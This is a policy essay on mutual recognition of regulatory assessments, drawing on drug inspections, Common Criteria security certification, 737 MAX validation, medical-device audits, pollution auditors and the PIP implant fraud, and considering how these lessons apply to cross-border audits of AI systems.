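For medicines, the 1998 agreement concerned government inspectorates. These visit factories to check good manufacturing practice, meaning the controls that keep a drug pure, correctly made and of the right strength. A European inspectorate and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might each inspect the same factory. The 1998 annex gave the two sides three years to decide whether their systems were equivalent, through joint training, joint inspections and exchanges of reports. But they promised only good-faith efforts as far as their resources allowed, and faced no penalty for running late. In March 2017, the European Medicines Agency's *European and US regulators agree on mutual recognition of inspections* still described the agreement as "not yet implemented".

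That month, the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) brought a replacement annex into effect. The EU had to assess one authority, the FDA, by 1 July 2017, while the FDA had to assess the inspectorates of all 28 member states individually.

Both sides used the same seven criteria. An authority needs:

- the legal power to inspect factories against a standard of good manufacturing practice
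- ethical management of conflicts of interest
- the ability to evaluate and reduce risks
- appropriate oversight of the factories in its territory
- sufficient resources, which it actually uses
- trained inspectors who can identify practices that may harm patients
- the tools to protect the public from poor-quality drugs

The authorities' procedures did not have to be identical. In the annex, the United States calls an authority that meets the criteria "capable" and the EU calls it "equivalent", so each could keep its own legal term. American drug law had also contained a provision on recognising foreign government inspections since 2012, and the new annex cites it. If the Council's complaint was right, OSHA had no comparable provision in 2003.

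The FDA wanted to see how each inspectorate worked. Each one had to submit an audit that experts from other inspectorates had carried out and that the FDA had been able to observe. It also had to send four inspection reports, the training files of the inspectors involved, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest, its procedures, and a list of the factories it supervised. According to the FDA, its investigators watched each inspectorate inspect a factory. Differences in how member states organised and governed their inspectorates made the assessment harder.

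The annex set deadlines for both sides. The totals below are cumulative.

| Date | Authorities due to have submitted their evidence | Assessments the FDA was due to have completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 2017 | 13 | 8 |
| 1 March 2018 | 17 | 12 |
| 1 June 2018 | 21 | 14 |
| 1 December 2018 | 28 | 20 |
| 15 July 2019 | 28 | 28 |

The FDA assigned two teams and allowed at most 70 days for each assessment once it had the translated documents. If every assessment took 70 days, the two teams would need 980 days to complete 28 assessments. The schedule left only 925 days between the first submission deadline and the last assessment deadline, so the FDA could not take the full 70 days every time.

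The whole annex would terminate if the FDA missed the last deadline even though the member states had sent their documents on time. The FDA met the first deadline by recognising eight authorities, including those of France, Italy and the United Kingdom, according to EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017). It recognised the last authority, Slovakia's, on 11 July, four days before the annex would have expired, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The deadline does not fully explain this result, since the two sides had been cooperating closely for several years, but the 1998 version had no comparable deadline.

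The FDA and 28 European inspectorates now normally rely on each other's inspections instead of sending their own teams across the Atlantic. RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that this would free resources for parts of the world where the risk may be greater. Recognition of all 28 inspectorates also let importers stop repeating certain tests in the EU on each batch of an American-made drug if the manufacturer had already done them in the United States.

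The annex defines relying on an inspection narrowly, as relying on the factual findings in the inspection document. An American official can accept a French inspector's description of a contaminated production line and still decide independently what American law requires. The FDA may reject a report that is inconsistent or contradicted by later quality defects. It may also inspect the French factory itself, though under the annex this should be the exception. To keep its status, a European authority must be audited every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audit. The annex also left out vaccines for people and medicines made from plasma until the two sides had more experience of joint inspections.

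### What accreditation bodies do under the EU–Canada protocol

The European Community and Canada agreed in 1998 to accept assessment results from each other's designated bodies, without accepting each other's technical rules. Their later trade agreement, CETA, has applied provisionally since September 2017 and contains a protocol intended to replace that arrangement. The protocol keeps the same principle but has accreditation bodies do much of the work of establishing whether assessors are competent. Governments still designate assessors and can object to them.

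Suppose a German laboratory wants to test electrical equipment for the Canadian market. If Canada recognises Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, then DAkkS can assess the laboratory's competence in Canadian requirements, and Canadian officials don't need to visit. DAkkS has to know the Canadian rules well enough to examine a laboratory on them, and an ordinary accreditation for German or EU rules would not establish that it does. EA, the European accreditation cooperation, and the Standards Council of Canada signed a cooperation agreement in 2016 to prepare for such work.

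The protocol covers products including toys, machinery, radio equipment and recreational boats. It lists medical devices only as candidates for later inclusion.

A regulator can still decline to rely on accreditation. Canada had accepted it as evidence in a treaty, but when commenters suggested in 2008 that OSHA accept tests from laboratories accredited under ILAC's arrangement, OSHA replied that it would first have to determine whether those laboratories were as effective as the ones it recognised.

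### How Swiss medical devices lost recognition

Switzerland and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in June 1999, and it entered into force three years later. Its chapters name particular laws, so a joint committee has to amend the chapters when those laws change. Such updates were routine for years. The EC-Switzerland Committee's *Decision No 2/2002* (2003), for example, made one only seven months after the agreement took effect, to reflect new legislation and changes in designating authorities.

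A new EU regulation on medical devices began to apply on 26 May 2021. Switzerland had revised its own rules to match, but the EU declined to update the medical-device chapter because it first wanted progress on a broader agreement about how Switzerland would follow EU law and settle disputes. The Swiss government broke off talks on that agreement the day the regulation began to apply.

Overnight, the EU began to treat Swiss manufacturers like those of any other non-member country. A company in Bern that had sold directly to hospitals in Munich now needed an authorised representative inside the EU, named on its labels, and its importer took on formal duties. The EU no longer accepted certificates from Swiss assessment bodies, so a company that had relied on one needed a new certificate from a notified body in the EU. Swiss authorities could no longer take part in the EU's shared system for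 monitoring devices on the market. Yet the devices and the technical requirements had barely changed, and nobody had found that Swiss assessors had become less competent.

Switzerland kept accepting EU certificates unilaterally because it relied on imported devices, and a second assessment could have interrupted supplies to its hospitals. It did require foreign manufacturers to appoint a representative in Switzerland, with deadlines that ran from the end of 2021, for the riskiest devices, to July 2022. In November 2022, the Swiss parliament instructed the government to also allow devices approved under non-European systems, such as the FDA's. In December 2024, Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package of agreements, which would update the recognition agreement once it is in force.

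### How much trade does recognition create?

These cases don't provide a reliable estimate of how much trade a treaty creates. Correia de Brito and colleagues rely on a survey of agreements, a review of clauses in trade agreements, and case studies. These methods are better suited to explaining how recognition works than to isolating its effect on exports.

Statistical estimates of treaties' effects also depend on the start date used. Dating EU–US recognition from December 1998 would count electrical equipment as covered, although that annex never worked as agreed, and medicines as covered almost two decades too early. This would tend to understate the benefits of recognition where it does operate. For radios, the estimate could overstate them. From 1997 the EU, the United States and other countries removed tariffs on much telecommunications equipment under a separate WTO agreement, so trade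 would probably have grown even without recognition.

The Swiss lapse looks like a cleaner test because the technical rules hardly changed on the day recognition ended, but the pandemic was already disrupting trade in medical goods at the time. For drug inspections, export figures would leave out part of the benefit, which is that inspectors save time and can better cover factories elsewhere.

### Conditions for treaty recognition

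Different limits, such as the 0.80 and 0.90 for the CV software, would not by themselves prevent a treaty. Whether both countries require a similar kind of check seems to matter more. For electrical equipment, one side required checks by an independent laboratory while the other mostly trusted the manufacturer, so they had little of equal value to exchange.

The regulator that must rely on the foreign assessment also has to be willing and legally able to do so. A trade ministry can sign a treaty without securing the regulator's willingness or its legal authority. The FDA spent years watching its counterparts work and then made the recognition decisions itself, whereas under the 1998 annex OSHA was supposed to rely on visits by authorities it had not chosen. Willingness is hard to observe in advance, but a treaty can test it by setting a deadline and making both sides lose something if they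 miss it.

Collecting evidence of competence directly takes a regulator a lot of work. The FDA gained close knowledge of 28 inspectorates this way, but it took about five years. Accreditation divides the work among many countries, but the regulator sees less of it. A country with a small regulator may have no alternative to accreditation, while one with a large regulator can be more skeptical of it.

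Treaties also need updating when the rules they cover change. Under the EU–US radio annexes, new rules apply automatically, so each side agrees in advance to rely on foreign assessors for requirements that haven't been written yet. The Swiss agreement required a joint decision, so either party could end recognition by withholding consent, without terminating the treaty. Automatic updating is safer for manufacturers, but a regulator may reasonably want to reassess the assessors when new rules require different skills, as new rules on AI often would.

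## Does recognition hold up for complex and security-sensitive products?

AI systems are harder to assess than radios. A radio stays the same after a laboratory tests it, and the laboratory can measure its emissions without learning the manufacturer's secrets. AI developers change their systems often, keep confidential much of what an assessor needs, and know far more about the systems than any outsider. Security software, airliners and medical devices raise some of the same difficulties, yet governments have relied on one another's assessments of all three for years.

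### How countries certify the security of IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The manufacturer first writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against which threats and in which configuration. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document. A national scheme, often part of the country's cybersecurity agency, then checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. According to the Common Criteria portal, all members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise these certificates.

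Because manufacturers write their own security targets, a certificate can be accurate and still nearly useless. The target for a firewall might assume that nobody administers it over the internet, although most customers do. Protection profiles reduce this problem by setting requirements for a whole class of products, so a buyer can compare two firewalls evaluated against the same profile.

The evaluation assurance level (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7, describes how closely the laboratory examined the product. At EAL 1, the evaluators mainly test whether the security functions work as documented. At EAL 2, the developer also supplies design information and its own test results, and the evaluators try fairly simple attacks. At EAL 4, they have access to the source code of the security functions, and EAL 7 requires a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level doesn't mean the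 product protects against more threats, since a product with very few security functions can reach EAL 4.

AI audits could use the same distinction between what a company claims and how thoroughly an auditor checks it. Suppose the CV company claims its shortlisting ratio never falls below 0.80. An auditor could spend an afternoon reading the company's own figures or a month testing the software and examining its training data. Both audits might end in the same certificate, so a regulator abroad would need to know which one the auditor had done.

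### Why members agreed to accept less

Under the May 2000 version of the arrangement, members accepted one another's Common Criteria (CC) certificates up to EAL 4. They ratified a narrower version on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Members now have to accept certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of experts writes for one class of product. Without such a profile, recognition covers only evaluations up to EAL 2, plus an optional check of how the developer fixes flaws. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* tells buyers to treat a certificate at EAL 3 or above as EAL 2 if it has no collaborative profile behind it. A manufacturer may therefore pay for an EAL 4 evaluation in Germany that Japan has to recognize only at EAL 2.

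The Common Criteria Management Committee, which runs the arrangement, gave its reasons in its *Vision Statement*. It wanted evaluation results that were "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective", and thought this required more standardisation. Mutual recognition would then be based on the level that the common profiles could achieve. This makes sense, because a deeper evaluation depends more on the evaluator's skill. Two laboratories should get the same result from the same scripted test, but may well find different weaknesses when they search the same source code.

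A smaller group of European countries went further under their own agreement, SOG-IS. They typically recognised certificates up to EAL 4, and higher ones in a few technical fields such as smart cards, according to Viou (2026). Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies in those fields meet regularly in closed working groups, where they discuss new attacks and agree how to rate them. They can trust one another's judgement on difficult questions partly because they have worked through many of the same cases.

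This system can keep confidential material secret because few people need to see it. The source code goes to one laboratory and, where necessary, to the scheme that supervises it. Members elsewhere see the published security target and a summary report, but usually not the laboratory's detailed findings. They rely on periodic reviews, in which experts from other members examine how a scheme works and follow some of its certifications. A frontier developer might accept a similar arrangement for its model weights, though it would have to trust the government of the country hosting the evaluator.

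The arrangement also has an exception for national security. A member may decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with its own law, particularly when the product will protect classified information. The refusal then covers only that use, so a government can accept a Korean certificate for the firewall at its tax office but require its own evaluation for the firewall at its defence ministry.

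Governments would almost certainly demand such an exception for AI. A narrow exception need not do much harm, but AI makes it harder to keep it narrow. A government can apply the exception to a firewall for the defence ministry and not to one for the tax office, but it may regard a general-purpose model as a security matter wherever people use it. If the exception covered the model instead of a particular use, it could deny recognition to most of the evaluations that governments care about.

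### What happens after a patch

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, by the standard's users' forum (CCUF), points out that the certificate no longer covers a product once it moves from version 1.0 to 1.0.1. If the update fixes a known flaw, a customer who must buy certified products can either keep running the flawed version or install the patch and lose the certificate.

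The members' solution is called assurance continuity. The developer analyses the effect of its changes and classifies them as minor or major. If the scheme agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the original certificate to the new version, a process called maintenance. If they are major, a laboratory must re-evaluate the product, although it can reuse much of the earlier work. Members can also have an unchanged product reassessed against newer attacks. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets minimum requirements for these procedures, and countries may add their own. The Swedish scheme now follows an edition from February 2024, according to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025).

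Certificate maintenance depends heavily on the developer. The American scheme, CCEVS, extended the certificate for ISC's product CertAgent after ISC had fixed defects and vulnerabilities and judged the changes minor, individually and together. Japan's scheme, run by the government agency IPA, limits maintenance to changes that developers can verify on their own responsibility, without a third-party evaluation. It also asks them to check the total effect of repeated changes since the first certification, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The first edition of the common rules, Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004), explicitly assumed that authorities had "an appropriate level of trust" in the developer and its evidence.

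Maintenance also leaves out new threats. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*, a guide for the European schemes, warns that it considers only the effect of changes to the product. Attackers may have developed a better method since the first evaluation, and only a re-evaluation would show whether the patched product resists it. A foreign buyer who sees a recent maintenance date could easily think that someone had checked the product against new attacks.

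This procedure would work less well for an AI model. The developer of a conventional program can often show that a patch changes one component and doesn't affect the security functions. Retraining can change the whole model, and engineers can't reliably predict how its behaviour will change by comparing the old and new weights. The CV company could not honestly call a retrained version a minor change before testing it.

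Some AI tests, however, are cheap to repeat. Once a laboratory has a suitable set of CVs, it can test each new release on them and report the new ratio the same day. A recognition agreement for AI could require such a test for every release and reserve the expensive expert examination for larger changes or fixed intervals. The developer should not see the test CVs, because it could tune the software to them.

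Certificates also expire. Since June 2019, Common Criteria has archived them after five years unless someone extends their validity. Some expire sooner. The sec-certs database *Common Criteria* lists an American certificate for network equipment from June 2026 that is valid for two years, while French certificates for identity-card software from the same weeks are valid for five. Even two years would be a long time for a frontier model, which its developer might replace within months.

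### The arrangement today and the EU's own scheme

The arrangement is still growing. It had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. In March 2023, 18 members ran schemes that issued certificates, and the five countries that joined in 2024 and 2025 all did so only to accept certificates. A country can therefore benefit without paying for its own scheme, but it has to rely on others' judgement. China, a major producer of IT equipment, has never joined.

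The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and New Zealand stopped in 2021, though both still accept certificates from other members. Britain's cybersecurity centre concluded that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security, and it noted that British demand for certificates was limited. The British decision is a caution for AI because it had nothing to do with distrust of foreign laboratories, and it shows that a member can come to doubt that certificates are worth producing even when the arrangement works as intended.

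The EU has replaced its members' separate schemes with a common one, the EUCC, which uses the same standard. It adopted the scheme in 2024, and certification bodies have been able to issue certificates under it since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Laboratories need accreditation and, for some work, an additional authorisation. Manufacturers must monitor their products and deal with vulnerabilities while a certificate is valid. ENISA's *EUCC certification scheme* states that the scheme has two levels of assurance and builds on the SOG-IS framework, which 17 member states already used.

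The European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework* states that all member states recognise certificates issued under the new EU scheme, EUCC. The old national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by atsec, a private company that certifies products under EUCC.

European countries still belong to the worldwide arrangement individually, and sec-certs lists the recent French certificates under EU scheme numbers. Outside Europe, the worldwide arrangement's limits apply, so a smart card with a demanding EU certificate would generally count as EAL 2 unless a collaborative profile covered it. For certificates from outside the EU, the EUCC regulation requires an agreement between the Union and the country concerned. Recognition within Europe is therefore backed by law and deeper than recognition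 between Europe and other countries. AI evaluation could develop in the same way, with a few countries accepting one another's expert judgements and a larger group accepting only standard tests.

### Approving an aircraft designed abroad

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The authority in the manufacturer's country does the main examination. Authorities elsewhere then validate its certificate, issuing their own approval after a more limited review. For a Boeing aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validates it. An EU-US agreement, in place since May 2011, and detailed procedures determine how far EASA gets involved.

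Boeing applied to both authorities in June 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, a version of its 737 with larger engines. EASA concentrated on the main novelties that had been pointed out to it, on new compliance problems and on differences between European and American rules, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Its engineers looked closely at features including the new engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. Both authorities approved the aircraft in March 2017.

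The aircraft also had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It acted on data from a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. EASA reports that nobody had adequately flagged MCAS to it as a new or critical function. Under the procedure, EASA was supposed to focus on what was new and important, but it depended on Boeing and the FAA to know what that was.

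The FAA had not understood the system well either. It later commissioned a review by experts from nine foreign authorities, NASA and its own staff. They found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of the system (Insurance Journal, 2019). Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the FAA had also delegated part of the certification to Boeing employees, some of whom worked under "undue pressures".

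Early on, Boeing's engineers classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic", which allowed a less rigorous analysis. The delegated employees, the FAA and EASA all relied on Boeing's account of its own aircraft, so each additional approval added very little independent evidence about MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found a second problem in the rule for modified aircraft, which lets a manufacturer reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The FAA had followed this rule, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects or how pilots would react. Boeing had designed MCAS for one flight situation and later adapted it to another, making it much more aggressive. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote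 that in complex systems, compliance with every applicable rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

All this would apply to a regulator that validated a foreign evaluation of an AI model. If the developer chose which capabilities to mention, the first evaluator might test only those, and the second might check only the first evaluator's work. The regulator could reduce this risk by running a few tests of its own choosing, including some that nobody had suggested. It would also need to look at the complete system after an update, because a model that was harmless as a chatbot may pose new risks once its developer connects it to a company's computers.

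One failure does not show that validation is generally unsafe. Hart also noted that over five years the world averaged only one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Authorities relied on one another's certificates throughout that period. A system with such a record can still fail badly on a design its procedures were not built to examine, and many AI systems would be such designs.

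### How EASA took back some of its trust

The first 737 MAX crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. On 7 November, the American regulator, the FAA, ordered changes to the instructions for pilots. Its European counterpart, EASA, was still following the FAA at that point and endorsed the order the same day.

After a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, the authorities acted separately. China grounded the aircraft type on 11 March. EASA suspended all flights of that type in Europe on 12 March, including those by foreign airlines. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. EASA had validated the FAA's certificate, but it did not need the FAA's consent to ground the aircraft.

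EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own examination. It reviewed the changes to MCAS and also looked for similar weaknesses in the rest of the flight control system. The work turned up several problems that went beyond the immediate cause of the crashes:

- Damage to one bundle of wires could have moved the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch without any command from the pilots.
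- The emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave pilots too much to do at once.
- In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents.

Boeing had to separate the wires and revise the procedure. EASA also set its own limits where it found Boeing's evidence unsatisfactory. For example, it prohibited a type of landing approach that needs very precise navigation, because Boeing had not adequately tested certain sensor failures and EASA's simulations gave unsatisfactory results.

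The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 Max to return to service in November 2020, and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities also approved it before EASA did so on 27 January 2021. China waited until December 2021. According to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA's director, Patrick Ky, stressed that the agency's own staff had tested the aircraft in flight and in simulators instead of leaving this to other authorities. EASA's report mentions an exception for one failure scenario, where its engineers relied partly on other authorities' tests because they needed Boeing's simulator and the pandemic had limited their access to it.

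Ky told the European Parliament that the agreement with the United States had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved. He said EASA would judge American aircraft more independently from then on. EASA also tied unfinished work on the 737 MAX to a later model, the 737-10, so Boeing would have to demonstrate improvements before EASA validated that aircraft. The EU kept the agreement, which allowed EASA to look more closely at future designs while the two sides continued to cooperate on routine work.

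This was a middle course between continuing as before and ending recognition altogether, and it was based on evidence about the quality of the assessment, unlike the EU's refusal to update its medical-device agreement with Switzerland. But EASA could do it only because it had its own engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing wanted access to the European market. A small AI regulator could ban a foreign model that worried it, but without experts and access to the model, it could not find out whether the ban was justified or what the developer should change. So a country that wants to be able to withdraw its trust later has to keep some testing capacity in the meantime, which reduces the savings from recognition.

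### One audit for five medical regulators

Each country where a company sells medical devices may send inspectors to check how it designs products and handles complaints. The Medical Device Single Audit Program replaces many of these visits with one audit. Its full members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, which ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and began full operation in 2017. A few other countries, including Argentina and South Korea, are affiliates and can use the results. The EU, the United Kingdom and the World Health Organization are observers.

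An auditor from a recognised private organisation visits the manufacturer every year, on a three-year cycle. The audit covers ISO 13485, the industry's international standard for quality management, and the specific requirements of each member country where the company sells, so a company that does not sell in Brazil can leave out the Brazilian requirements. The regulators did not have to merge their laws first, because the auditor asks the common questions once and then adds the national ones.

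All auditors grade their findings from 1 to 5 under a method that an international group of regulators and industry representatives published in 2012. A finding starts at 1 if it concerns a part of the quality system that affects devices only indirectly, such as document control, and at 3 if the part affects them more directly, such as the design process. The auditor adds one point if a recent audit found the same fault, one if the company has no documented procedure for the task, and one if defective devices have left the company. The grade is capped at 5.

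Suppose an auditor finds for the first time that a company has released an insulin pump without properly testing its software. The finding starts at grade 3 and rises to 4 because defective pumps have reached customers. If the company also had no written procedure for such tests, the grade would be 5. The auditing organisation must alert the regulators within five working days if it records a single grade 5 or more than two grade 4s, or if it discovers fraud or a threat to public health.

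Regulators can then use the audit reports differently. The FDA uses them in place of its routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. Canada requires a certificate from the programme before it licenses any device above its lowest risk class. Australia, Brazil and Japan use the reports as evidence in their own procedures. No regulator has to approve a device because another has done so, and a good audit does not replace the review of the device itself.

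Supervision is also closer than in ordinary accreditation. The regulators' own staff assess the auditing organisations, visit their offices and watch their auditors at work in factories, where peer evaluators in the accreditation network don't normally go. The programme's members also read the audit reports, so they have a regular chance to notice an auditor who finds suspiciously few problems.

Few companies joined the programme during its pilot. Numbers rose sharply as Canada prepared to make the certificate compulsory from January 2019, since companies would otherwise have lost the Canadian market. Several thousand manufacturing sites now take part, but given the Canadian requirement, this does not show that companies find the programme attractive in itself. The EU lets its notified bodies take the audit reports into account in their surveillance but does not accept them as a substitute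 for its own assessment. An entirely voluntary AI programme might also attract few developers until at least one large market required it.

The programme suits products that change often, because the auditor examines how a company controls changes in general. At the CV company, the auditor could ask who can stop a release that fails the bias test, and whether anyone has done so. Countries A and B could both use the findings, even though their limits differ. The auditor would still depend largely on the company's records, so one of the regulators would occasionally need to test the software itself and compare the results.

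Confidentiality would be a greater obstacle for frontier developers. A device manufacturer in the programme accepts that several governments may read about its failings. An AI developer might accept this for an audit of its management, but probably not for a report that describes how to get around a model's safeguards. The auditors could put such details in a separate file for the one or two governments that need them. The other regulators would know only the grade of the finding, and would have to decide whether they trusted the auditor enough to act on it.

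## Can the assessors be trusted when their clients choose and pay them?

In most of the systems described so far, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. If the auditor in country A fails the CV software, it may lose the CV company as a client, and other software companies may hear of it and go elsewhere. If the auditor passes everything, it keeps its clients and saves money on testing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that auditors of company accounts, food safety and industrial pollution usually face the same conflict of interest. An auditor can give in to it without being corrupt, because audit evidence is often open to interpretation. The paper cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's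 interests.

### Recognition and the most lenient assessor

Suppose ten countries each have one assessment body. Nine of the bodies wrongly pass 5% of defective systems, and the tenth wrongly passes 40%. (The numbers are invented.) If each country accepts only its own body's certificates, the lenient body can do harm only in its home market, and the other nine countries let in 5% of the defective systems that companies submit.

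Suppose the ten countries now agree to recognise one another's bodies. A company with a defective system can apply to any of them, and if it knows which one is lenient, it will go there. It then has a 40% chance of wrongly getting a certificate that counts in all ten countries. If it were assigned a body at random, the chance would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

Each of the ten bodies is equally accurate in both cases. A regulator who knew only their average error rate of 8.5% would badly underestimate the risk, because companies with defective systems have the most reason to seek out the lenient body.

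A company can also gain from recognition when all the bodies are equally careful. Suppose its system has a defect, and it applies to three bodies in turn without telling any of them about earlier refusals. If each has a 5% chance of missing the defect and their errors are independent, all three catch it with a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the company has a 14.3% chance of getting a certificate it doesn't deserve. But bodies that use the same test will tend to miss the same defects, so repeated attempts would help less.

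Random assignment does not solve this problem if the company can discard an unwelcome report and ask for a new draw from the ten bodies. Three attempts would then give it a 23.4% chance of at least one wrong pass (1 − 0.915³).

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

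Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit.
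- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. About 73% of them lay between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of cases.

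The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because honest audits exposed them to the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity cut off, which the regulator kept for plants far above the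 limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but it started at the same time for all plants under the new rules. Some false reporting also continued. At these plants, 39% of the auditors' particle readings still lay just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken over time, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

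An AI regulator could adopt repeated measurements for some parts of an audit. A second laboratory could measure the CV software's shortlisting ratio again and compare the results. It would be harder to check an auditor's judgement that recruiters have a real chance to overrule a ranking, because two honest auditors might disagree.

### Do reputation and competition keep assessors honest?

Certifiers respond that their business depends on trust. If a certifier passes bad products, people will eventually stop valuing its certificates, so a sensible certifier would rather lose a client than damage its reputation. Buyers, they say, can also switch to the most reliable certifier.

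There is some evidence for this view. Even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge somewhat more, according to a companion paper that Duflo and colleagues cite. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, under which clients also choose and pay their certifiers. Certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and companies with such practices performed better environmentally. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to seek certification.

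In Gujarat, however, the reward for accuracy was too small. The plants bought the audits, and the regulator considered them unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality. An auditor could therefore win more work with a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in markets with few auditors, but they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States did not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. They mention a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

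In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 code-of-conduct audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or consisted only of men. These findings are observational, so some of the patterns may have other causes. For example, a returning team might find fewer violations because the supplier has corrected some. Still, the result on payment fits the evidence from Gujarat and from credit ratings.

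Reputation should be the strongest check on certifiers when the people who rely on a certificate choose the certifier and soon learn about its mistakes. Mutual recognition makes that choice less likely, because an employer in country B sees the same accreditation mark on every certificate and has little reason to ask who issued it. With recruitment software, mistakes may also stay hidden for years. A woman the software wrongly ranks low will probably never find out, let alone learn which auditor passed it.

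### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and sold them in many countries. EU law let it apply to a notified body of its choice, and it chose the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had filled many implants with a different gel from the one in its approved design. A criminal investigation later dated the start of the fraud to October 2002.

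TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance. It never had the implants inspected or examined PIP's business records, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which relies on a German court's account of the facts. French judges, however, found that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, which makes the failure harder to excuse. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, recounts that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, roughly as many as in the previous three years together. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not falsify the figures for the approved gel. Its employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew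 an audit was coming.

TÜV argued in court that the comparison was much harder than it sounds, because the auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that PIP's implants had not ruptured unusually often before late 2009. TÜV Rheinland's own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), stresses that the company's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of the fraud.

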